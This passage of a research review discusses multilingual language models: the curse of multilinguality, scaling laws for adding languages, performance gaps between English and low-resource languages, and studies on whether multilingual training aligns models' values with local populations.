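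A small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly even in English. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping, booking and similar tasks on websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. For the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 tested, the completion rate in the other languages was never more than 6.7 points below the English rate, but only because the model completed just 12.7% of the English tasks.

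A language that already scores well has little room to improve. Burkert and colleagues found that translation scores rose from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource languages over successive model releases, and from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource ones. This ceiling explains part of the narrowing but probably not all of it, because the low-resource languages closed 27% of the distance to a perfect score and the high-resource ones only 17%. The newer models differ from the older ones in size, data and post-training, so the trend doesn't show that training on more languages caused the narrowing.

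### Help and competition between languages

Related languages share words, grammar and subject matter, so training a model on one can improve its performance in another. But in a model of fixed size, all the languages share the same parameters, so each added language leaves less capacity for the others. Adding languages to such a model improves its performance at first, especially in languages with little text, and then lowers it. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues called this decline the "curse of multilinguality".

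*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains that each language needs some parameters of its own, even when it shares many with others, so enough languages can exhaust a model's capacity. A small model's predictions are a rougher version of a large model's in a high-resource language, but they differ much more in a low-resource language, because the small model also lacks the benefit that a large model gets from other languages.

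In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues used small models and 250 languages to measure how multilingual training affects low-resource and high-resource languages. According to the summary in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), adding other languages helped a low-resource language about as much as adding up to a third more text in that language, and languages with similar grammar helped more. A language with 30 million words of text might do as well as if it had 40 million. Performance in high-resource languages got worse. Both changes would narrow the gap, but Swahili speakers don't benefit when a model gets worse at English.

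### How much larger a multilingual model must be

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated what it costs to add languages without making any of them worse. They ran 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages. For a model with $N$ parameters that learns $K$ languages from $D$ tokens in each, they split the loss, the penalty for poor predictions, into three parts:

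$$\text{loss}=L_\infty+\text{capacity term}+\text{text term}$$

$$\text{capacity term}=\frac{A\,K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}\qquad\text{text term}=\frac{B\,K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The capacity term reflects the limited size of the model, and the text term reflects the limited amount of text in each language. The researchers estimated $\phi$ at 0.11, so adding languages increases the capacity term, and $\psi$ at −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the amount of text that each one needs. If a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model size and the amount of text per language the same, the capacity term grows by about 16% and the text term shrinks by about 5%.

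To quadruple the number of languages without increasing the loss, a developer would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens. For example, a model with one billion parameters that learned ten languages from 100 billion tokens would need 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens for 40 languages. Each language's share would fall from 10 billion tokens to about 6.9 billion, but training on the other languages would make up for the reduction. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation. The harm from adding languages is therefore mild, and a developer can avoid it with a larger model and longer training.

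The formula is less useful for the languages that are furthest behind. Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same number of tokens when they fitted it, and ignored the effect of repeating text. Few low-resource languages have 6.9 billion tokens of text. In separate runs on Hindi and Swahili, they found diminishing returns once a model had trained on the same text many times. The formula also gives the resources needed to keep every language at its existing level, so a developer who followed it exactly would leave the gap between the original languages unchanged.

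#### Which languages help one another

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much one language helps another. They compared a model trained only on a language with a model of the same size that divided its training equally between that language and a second one. If the first model reaches some loss after $d$ tokens, and the second needs $d_{\text{bi}}$ tokens in total to reach the same loss, the transfer score is:

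$$\text{transfer}=\frac{2d-d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

When $d$ is 42 billion tokens, the bilingual model would need 84 billion if the second language had no effect. The score is 0.5 if it needs 63 billion and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a second language usually slowed learning. That is compatible with a negative $\psi$. The formula separates the help from a second language from the competition for space in the model, but each score combines the two because these models all had two billion parameters. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from additional training signals.

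English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B had almost no relation to how much B helped A ($r=-0.11$), although French and Spanish helped each other about equally. English lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, since it gained less from other languages than they gained from it.

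### When adding languages hurts

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, question whether the number of languages matters at all. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, whereas Chang and colleagues' models had at most 45 million. In their main test, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, keeping English at 40% and raising the number of other languages from 25 to 400. They divided the remaining tokens among those languages either in proportion to how much text each had or by temperature sampling, which gives small languages a larger share.

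| Other languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

When each language had its natural share of the training text, the number of languages made no difference to the loss on English. With temperature sampling, the English loss rose by 0.032, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. Losses in other languages rose by up to about 0.1, partly because each had less text. When the researchers kept the amount of text in the original languages fixed, losses rose less.

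Foroutan and colleagues conclude that limited capacity and poor-quality text cause the curse of multilinguality, rather than the number of languages. Their result for natural shares only weakly supports this, because they added languages from largest to smallest. The last 200 were so small that they barely reduced the other languages' share of the training data, and the model probably learned little of them either. Longpre and colleagues gave each language an equal share, so each added language reduced the others' shares substantially. This difference in sampling could explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

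A second experiment shows that the gap can widen without performance falling in any language. Foroutan and colleagues fixed the amount of text in 29 other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top. Performance in English improved, while performance in the other languages stayed about the same even when English reached 60% of the data. When they instead kept the total at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages began to fall once English passed about 40%, because English was displacing their text. The order in which the languages were introduced in training made no lasting difference.

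The clearest evidence that languages compete for a model's capacity comes from models that read text as images. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), the researchers kept the data and computation for each language fixed as they added others, so the original languages lost no training. Scores in the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model recovered the losses and scored highest on every benchmark. Adding languages that shared a script with the original ones lowered scores as much as adding languages in new scripts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps because it lets languages share tokens, which these models don't have.

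*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, in principle, the capacity of a model's representation space has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to preserve its quality. Going from 10 languages to 100 would thus require as much added capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof applies to ideal representations, and the same paper finds that trained models still deteriorate, by an amount that depends on data, computation and the method of evaluation. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that better-chosen text in each language reduces interference between languages. Adding languages therefore hurts performance most when the model is small, when the new text replaces existing text, or when the developer repeats a lot of poor text to make up for a shortage in a small language.

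### Labelling proverbs in seven languages

In *Wisdom in Unity*, Alomair, Alsubaie and colleagues (2026) tested whether multilingual training helps with figurative language. They trained existing models to label proverbs as literal or figurative. Their data contain 6,787 proverbs in Arabic, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, grouped into 742 concepts, each a saying with its counterparts in other languages. For "No sweet without sweat", the German counterpart is *Ohne Fleiß kein Preis* ("no prize without diligence"), and a French one says that people make their butter through labour.

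The researchers tested five models: logistic regression, a simple statistical method based on word counts; two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R Large; and two chat models, Cohere's Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (3 billion). They trained each one on the source-language proverbs plus 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the translations. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on literal and figurative proverbs and has a maximum of 1.

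| Macro-F1 by share of translations | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.561 | 0.572 |
| mBERT | 0.516 | 0.591 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| XLM-R Large | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.487 | 0.581 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.524 | 0.342 | 0.616 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.620 |

Each of the five models did better with all the translations than with none. Most of the gain came with the first 50% of the translations, although XLM-R made about two-fifths of its gain after that. Aya's score collapsed at 10% before recovering. A model that called every proverb literal would score 0.340 on this test, so XLM-R and Qwen apparently started out unable to do the task, and much of their gain came from learning the task itself.

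The paper's scores for each language also show what happened to the gap. These are the English scores and the averages of the other six languages:

| Macro-F1 | English, 0% | Others, 0% | English, 100% | Others, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.530 | 0.393 | 0.575 | 0.549 |
| mBERT | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| XLM-R Large | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.591 | 0.538 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.587 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
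| Qwen2.5 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.604 | 0.621 |

The gap nearly closed for logistic regression and reversed for mBERT, Aya and Qwen. It widened for XLM-R, entirely because of Arabic, where the model's score stayed at 0.333. Only 226 of the 6,787 proverbs are Arabic, so the Arabic scores are the least certain. Japanese scores remained below English scores in four of the five models.

#### The same number of examples

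Adding translations also adds examples, which might have helped whatever language they were in. Alomair and colleagues therefore compared adding 300 more English proverbs with adding 300 translations, 50 in each of the other six languages. They tested each model on proverbs in those six languages and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Macro-F1 | Before | With 300 English | With 300 multilingual |
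|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.421 | 0.460 | 0.511 |
| mBERT | 0.497 | 0.527 | 0.574 |
| XLM-R Large | 0.373 | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.458 | 0.411 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.368 | 0.411 | 0.440 |
| Average | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.464 |

Adding multilingual examples led to scores 3.3 points higher on average than adding English ones. The difference was reliable for every model except XLM-R, where the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 1.7 points. But XLM-R and Aya both scored lower with either set of added examples than without, and for Aya the multilingual examples came out ahead only because they lowered its score less.

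The test also doesn't show whether a mixture of languages helps in itself. The 300 translations were in the same six languages as the test, so the result may mean only that French examples help with French proverbs. The researchers could have checked this by adding examples in five of the languages and testing the sixth.

#### Culture-specific proverbs

The largest gains were on proverbs that the researchers class as culture-specific, meaning that interpreting them requires cultural, religious or local knowledge. With all translations included rather than none, scores on these proverbs rose by 0.282 for Aya, 0.292 for mBERT, 0.327 for logistic regression, 0.348 for XLM-R and 0.448 for Qwen. Gains on the whole test ranged from 0.073 to 0.278.

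These figures come from 109 test items, which cover fewer than 109 concepts because one proverb can appear in several languages. All five confidence intervals excluded zero, but the gains for Aya ($p=0.082$) and Qwen ($p=0.090$) were not significant in a second statistical test. XLM-R's gain is 0.348 in one of the paper's tables and 0.518 in another.

The labels are a more serious weakness. People labelled 83 concepts, and programs labelled nearly all the rest. One program decided whether each original proverb was figurative, and the researchers copied its decision to every translation, even if the translator had replaced the image. A second program decided which concepts were culture-specific, and the researchers disagreed with it on 18% of the 149 concepts they checked by hand. Only 6% of the concepts labelled by people were culture-specific, so on a similar set a program that never used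 that label would have made fewer mistakes. The published scores also imply that 42 of the 109 culture-specific test items are labelled "literal", although the researchers treat culture-specific meaning as a kind of figurative meaning.

A higher score therefore mostly means closer agreement with another program's labels. Even with perfect labels, the task would not measure values, because a model can recognise that a proverb about butter is figurative without knowing what it advises.

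### The gap in current models

On knowledge questions, the strongest current models have almost no gap. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives its models' scores on Global MMLU as a percentage of their English scores:

| Share of English score (%) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 87.0 |

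Performance drops far more in Yoruba with Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, than with Fable. *HealMed* (2026), which tested 14 models on medical questions, found even larger differences between models. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, while none of the open or specialised medical models exceeded 60%. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian languages, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% on mathematics in English and 96.4% in low-resource languages. Although the gap is under three points, the error rate was more than four times as high in the low-resource languages.

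Longer tasks show a larger gap. In Caciolai and colleagues' main test, an agent succeeded if at least one of three attempts was correct:

| Success rate (%) | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

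Part of this gap comes from flaws in the test. The researchers translated the tasks by machine, and one English request for events whose "titles" begin with "Research" became a request about job titles in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For Claude, they attributed 55% of the gap to the model's own failures, 35% to translation defects and 10% to errors by the grading program. Claude scored 14 points lower outside English on single attempts, so its own failures would account for roughly eight of those points. It could often complete a task in another language, but less consistently than in English.

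Small losses at each step may explain why agents have larger gaps between languages than models that answer one question. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) divided mathematics problems into stages and found that models did worse in low-resource languages at reading the numbers, worse still at the intermediate calculations, and worst at the final answer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% in Bengali, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake 82% of the time in English and 67% in Bengali.

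Newer models don't always have smaller gaps. Monjur and colleagues tested three small commercial models on their websites:

| | English success (%) | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |

The last four columns give the difference from English in percentage points. GPT-6 Luna was further behind English than its predecessor in every language except Amharic. Llama 3.1, an older open model with eight billion parameters, scored 40.9% in English and 6.4% in Amharic. Neither of these agent tests included Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap on long tasks may be smaller in the strongest models. Monjur and colleagues also found that open models did substantially better in the low-resource languages after training on a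 small set of recorded tasks from the study's websites. This suggests that part of the gap comes from a lack of practice at such tasks and can be fixed without another round of pretraining.

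## Whether training on more languages makes a model's values more local

Claude Fable 5.2 answers knowledge questions almost as well in Swahili as in English, but this doesn't show that its advice in Swahili is any closer to what Kenyans or Tanzanians think. One hypothesis is that as a model's coverage of a language grows, or its skill in that language improves, its answers to questions about values move towards those of the language's speakers. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a testable version, in which the one of two same-sized models trained on more text from a culture should match surveys of that culture better. For example, an Arabic model with 13 billion parameters should agree with Egyptians more than an English model of that size.

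### What the claim assumes

More text in a language would reliably have this effect only if three things were true:

1. The text reflects what the language's speakers value.
2. The model keeps those values tied to the language.
3. Post-training leaves them in place.

The first assumption is doubtful for any language whose web pages are largely translations or come from a small group of writers. The evidence on the second is mixed. Training mT5 further in one language changed its answers in others. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, but the gap between two languages can shrink or reverse from one topic to the next. When the researchers grouped languages by these shifts, the groups mixed languages from different cultural blocs proposed by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, such as Western, Islamic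 and Hindu. On the third assumption, Ziaei found that instruction tuning made a model's predictions much more uniform, especially for people outside the West.

Training on more languages could still make a model's values somewhat more local, because even a weak link between text and values should have some effect. But *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that weak language skills can distort measures of a model's values. If a developer improves a model's Hindi, its answers may move closer to those Indians give simply because it now understands the questions.

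### Skill in a language and agreement with its speakers

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are more skilled in a language also express more local values in it. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, whereas answers in Portuguese could reflect the values of either Portugal or Brazil.

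For each of 35 topics, including divorce, the death penalty and confidence in the press, the researchers calculated a value polarity score, the share of a population in favour. For people, they used the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and counted everyone on the affirmative side of the scale's midpoint as in favour. For models, they wrote a prompt that described a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, and asked the model to summarise the interviews rather than give an opinion. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each summary as for, against or neither. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to who the citizens were.

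Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 Danes say divorce is justifiable, which gives a polarity score of 0.80. A model writes ten interviews in Danish, of which six are for divorce, three are against and one is neither. Its score is:

$$\text{polarity}=\frac{\text{for}}{\text{for}+\text{against}}=\frac{6}{6+3}\approx 0.67$$

The researchers then compared how people and the model rank the topics. With invented scores for four topics:

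| Topic | People | Model | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce is justifiable | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| The press deserves confidence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| Employers should put citizens before immigrants | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| Cheating on taxes is justifiable | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |

The measure of cultural alignment is Spearman's rank correlation, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a topic and $n$ is the number of topics:

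$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

The correlation would still be 0.8 if the model halved all its scores. A high correlation therefore shows that a model tends to give higher scores to more popular positions, but not that its scores match how popular each position is.

#### What the regression found

The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of skill from that of noise:

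$$\text{alignment}=\alpha_{\text{model}}+\beta_1\,\text{consistency}+\beta_{\text{family, language}}\,\text{skill}$$

Each model has its own starting level, $\alpha$. Skill is the model's average score on three or four benchmarks in the language. Consistency is the correlation between the model's polarity scores when it answers questions on the same topics again.

For Gemma, greater skill went with closer alignment in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, it did so reliably only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative. The ranges of skill below are averages of the published benchmark scores:

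| | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, range of skill (%) | 37–69 | 30–66 | 40–65 | 37–64 |
| OpenAI, range of skill (%) | 60–88 | 67–74 | 60–72 | 72–87 |
| OpenAI, effect of skill ($\beta$) | 0.11 | 0.009 | −0.19 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI, p-value | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that skill helps up to a threshold, because a model has to understand the question and follow instructions before it can reproduce anybody's values. Beyond that, other things matter more. The ranges fit this idea, since most of the OpenAI models start roughly where Gemma stops. One weakness of the test is that the OpenAI models differ by only seven or eight points in Danish, which is too little to show much of a relationship even if there is one.

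The Dutch result is better evidence against a simple link because of the difference between two models, not because the effect is negative. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same average skill in Dutch (71.7% and 71.4%), but GPT-4o matched Dutch values notably better. Skill can't explain that difference, so something else in OpenAI's training probably does. Each slope is also based on only three models.

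On one of the Danish benchmarks, which tests idioms, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained 82% correctly and GPT-4 Turbo 94.5%, but GPT-4 Turbo did not reliably agree with Danes more. This is consistent with the idea that understanding a community's figurative speech and sharing its values are separate abilities.

#### Noise and American values

Consistency had a much clearer effect than skill, with a coefficient of 0.62. When the researchers resampled the survey's human respondents, the polarity scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. The models were less consistent than that, particularly outside English. Part of consistency's effect is arithmetic, because noise lowers any correlation. If a model's consistency is 0.36, its expected correlation with a population is at most about $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$, even if its average answers match that population perfectly. A developer could therefore raise a model's alignment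 score just by making its answers more consistent.

The highest alignment of any model was about 0.4, while most of the countries in the study correlated with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. Americans, like the people of most other countries in the comparison, would therefore represent Danes better than any of these models would.

The researchers also checked whether each model was closer to Americans or to the language's own speakers. Five of the six models were closer to Americans in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. If models took their values straight from pretraining text, they should have matched local speakers in both Danish and Dutch, and if post-training in English had replaced those values, they should have matched Americans in both. The mixed result fits neither explanation well, although the bias toward Americans shrank in the larger Gemma models in Dutch and in OpenAI's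 later models in Danish.

This study is good evidence that skill doesn't guarantee alignment, but it is a limited test of the wider claim. The models it compared differed in skill, but researchers hadn't deliberately trained them on different mixtures of languages. It also measured how models portray a country's citizens, which may differ from the advice the models would give one of those citizens.

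Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite some contrary evidence from a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, in which alignment with survey answers rose steadily as Qwen2.5 models increased in size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Asking in a country's own language also improved the match modestly. The gains with size are compatible with a threshold, since the smallest models probably struggled with the task itself.

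### Models built for one region

If more text in a language made a model's values more local, the effect should be clearest in models built for one region. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models built for Indian users, including Sarvam-M and Nanda, with six global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. To compare values, they used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. They tested knowledge of customs with questions such as whether a dinner guest in India may eat with her left hand.

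The Indian models were no better aligned with Indians than the global models were. On values, the average American was closer to Indian opinion than any of the models. Training a global model for India sometimes made it less aligned with Indians, and different ways of prompting the models to bring out Indian values made little difference. The researchers also ran a version of the earlier GPT-4o writing experiment with 115 Indian participants. Suggestions from an Indian model and from a global model both made the essays more Western or more exotic.

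This is a serious problem for the claim, but it mostly concerns languages added late in training. Some of the Indian models were global models that developers had trained further on Indian text, so they started with the original models' values. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially for pretraining. That may be right, but testing it would require an Indian model pretrained on a large amount of such text.

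Pretraining on more languages did not bring BLOOMz closer to local values than other models, though only about 30% of its pretraining data was in English. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) tested it and four other models on 237 statements based on the World Values Survey. In English, BLOOMz did not consistently give the American majority's answer for 197 of the statements, while the other models fell short on 97 to 117. It also had the worst match in every other language tested. However, BLOOMz answered inconsistently, so its low scores may reflect noise more than a difference in values.

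The best sign of movement in the predicted direction comes from Hindi. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression in nearly every language, but that some gave more traditional, survival-oriented answers in Hindi. Survey respondents in South Asia often lean the same way. This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding, because a model can move towards Indian views in Hindi and still end up closer to American ones.

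### Multilingual models and stereotypes

The best-controlled comparison of multilingual and monolingual pretraining measured stereotypes. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five models on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and a sixth on equal parts of all five. Each model had about 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 52 billion tokens.

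The researchers translated two English tests into the other languages. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "John ran into his old football friend" and a version about Shaniqua. An unbiased model should assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence about half the time. BBQ consists of questions about short stories, such as who stayed in the car after a minor crash involving a white man and a black woman. Some stories don't contain the answer, and the correct reply is then that it isn't clear.

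The multilingual model was less biased than the monolingual ones on CrowS-Pairs in all five languages, and its overall accuracy on BBQ was higher. This is evidence that mixing languages can reduce stereotyping. But the multilingual model read only a fifth as much text in each language, so it may have scored as less biased because it understood less. A model that understood nothing would have no preference between the sentences in CrowS-Pairs and would get a perfect score for fairness. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, the multilingual model scored between 27% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the monolingual models scored between 32% and 35%.

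The BBQ results are open to the same doubt. The multilingual model did much better when the story didn't give the answer but worse when it did. Nie and colleagues think the mixture of languages made the model more cautious. A general preference for the reply "It's not clear" would produce the same pattern. Training a monolingual model on a fifth as much text would show whether weaker understanding explains the result.

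Earlier studies disagree about the effect. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues, 2023) found the strongest bias in monolingual English models, while the multilingual mGPT-2 sometimes preferred the opposite of the stereotype. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) measured bias in how models judge the sentiment of text about different groups, in five languages including Chinese and Hebrew. It found that multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on this bias and that multilingual fine-tuning was likely to increase it.

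That study also found, according to Nie and colleagues' summary, that the models favoured whichever groups were dominant in each language's culture. A model that behaves like this has become more local, but in a way few people would want. Reducing stereotypes and agreeing more closely with a language's speakers are therefore different goals, and we can learn little about the second from evidence that multilingual training helps with the first. Nie and colleagues also tested mainly translated American stereotypes, so their tests could have missed German or Italian ones that their model had learned.

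### Training and prompting for a particular population

Developers can also train a model on survey answers or put such answers in the prompt, rather than relying on language alone to convey values.

#### Fine-tuning on survey answers

For each model, Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five types of people whose views on God it had predicted worst, and fine-tuned it on those people's answers to other questions. For Bielik, the Polish model, all five types were American. Each of the 1,180 training examples paired a description of a person with the most common answer that real people of that type gave to a question about politics, family or another non-religious subject. Training took less than 15 minutes on one chip.

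The table shows the average change in distance between the models' and people's answers to the question about God. A negative figure is an improvement.

| | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five target types | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American types | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak types | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese types | +50.2% | +27.6% |

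Bielik improved on all five of its targets, although the training data never mentioned religion. The researchers conclude that it had learned how Americans of these types answer surveys in general. Judging by the other rows, though, Bielik seems to have simply learned to predict higher numbers for everyone, which helped with religious Americans and Slovaks and hurt with secular Chinese people. Its predictions got worse for six of the 12 other American types, which is hard to explain if it had learned about American culture. After training, the five types it predicted worst were all older Chinese people.

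Qwen got worse on four of its five targets. The researchers suspect its smaller size and earlier post-training, but it also had fewer examples and started from a worse position. The experiment used only one test question and three countries, so it can't separate these causes. It does show that an average over all groups can hide serious damage, since neither model's average change on the non-target types was statistically significant.

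The content of training data may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. If this holds more widely, a developer who wants a model to respect Japanese views should look for text that expresses them, whatever its language.

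#### One model for three countries

*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict value judgements in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on moral questions in Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 78.5% for China, 71.5% for Indonesia and 91.6% for Sri Lanka, an average of 80.5%.

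The untrained model had averaged 63.9%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the published accuracies are consistent with a small test of 158 Chinese, 74 Indonesian and 41 Sinhala questions, whereas the final test had 5,475. Some of the improvement also had little to do with values. For example, adjusting the probability threshold for accepting a Sinhala statement added 2.6 points to the Sri Lankan score.

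A single set of added parameters for all three countries averaged 79.6% before that adjustment, while separate sets for each country averaged 77.0%. This looks like helpful transfer between cultures, though part of the difference comes from 85 extra Sinhala questions that improved the shared version. The system also worked on new questions from the same three collections, but Kotalawala and Jayatilleke did not test it on other countries or languages. Their prompts also named the value at stake in each question, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

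#### Examples in the prompt

Choenni and Shutova tried a method that needs no training. They inserted five similar statements, completed with the majority answer in the target country, before each statement from the World Values Survey. For example, a statement that the speaker disagrees that immigration increases crime might come before a question about immigration and terrorism.

They tested models from 2024 and earlier on statements each model had not already answered perfectly. In English, with the United States as the target, the examples improved between 51% (BLOOMz) and 73% (Llama 3) of these answers. In the 13 other languages, each paired with one country, the examples improved between 49% and 76%, depending on the model and language. When an English answer improved, most of its error usually disappeared.

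The method therefore carried over to many languages, and to statements that weren't among the examples. But the examples were often so similar to the test statement that the model may have just continued a pattern. Choenni and Shutova found a few explanations that gave agreement with the earlier statements as the reason for agreeing. They also left out statements that the models already answered perfectly, so the percentages don't count any of those answers that the examples made worse. They acknowledge that people rarely ask a chat assistant survey questions, and say they don't know whether the examples would affect ordinary conversation.

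Naming a country in the prompt is simpler still, and Luther and Brown (2025) found in *The American Ghost in the Machine* that it moved seven of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closer to the intended culture. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

These targeted methods have produced clearer gains than wider language coverage, but mostly on questions similar to those used to steer or train the model. Asking local people which answers they prefer may not solve this. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons users gave for preferring one model's answer in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with its values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Training on these preferences would therefore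 mostly teach the model to be helpful.

### Whether a model should match the majority

Under all these methods, a model succeeds if its values closely match a population's. Critics object that this can entrench the majority's prejudices. For example, if most people in a country think men have more right to scarce jobs, a model that perfectly matched their views would advise women there to let men have those jobs.

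Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) looked for evidence of this trade-off in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models and had three of them (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the charters of Southeast Asian, Arab and African states. Including the regional charters partly addresses the complaint that human rights are only a Western standard. BLOOM and Qwen, which matched WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries less closely, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated rights, especially women's rights; some models agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

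The difference is small, and some of it could come from labeling errors, since a manual check found that the judging models were right 91% of the time. The five models also differed in age, size and post-training, so BLOOM may have agreed with sexist statements because it had less training in how to behave, not because it represented more cultures. The study shows that a less Western model isn't automatically better, but it doesn't establish that representing more cultures causes the violations.

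A different problem is that matching a country's majority leaves out its minorities. If 55% of a country thinks that adult children should house their parents, a model that always gives the majority's answer disagrees with the other 45% every time. A national target can hide a lot of disagreement. Yao and colleagues surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and found that demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 on a questionnaire about basic values, compared with 0.354 between cultures.

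When Yao and colleagues had models imitate members of these communities, the models' answers varied less than people's. The answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Models trained for the region had similar problems. The imitations were also usually closer to what people believed their community thought than to what those people thought themselves. A model trained on such imitations could repeat people's mistakes about each other's views, like the landlords who wrongly believed others would turn away unmarried couples.

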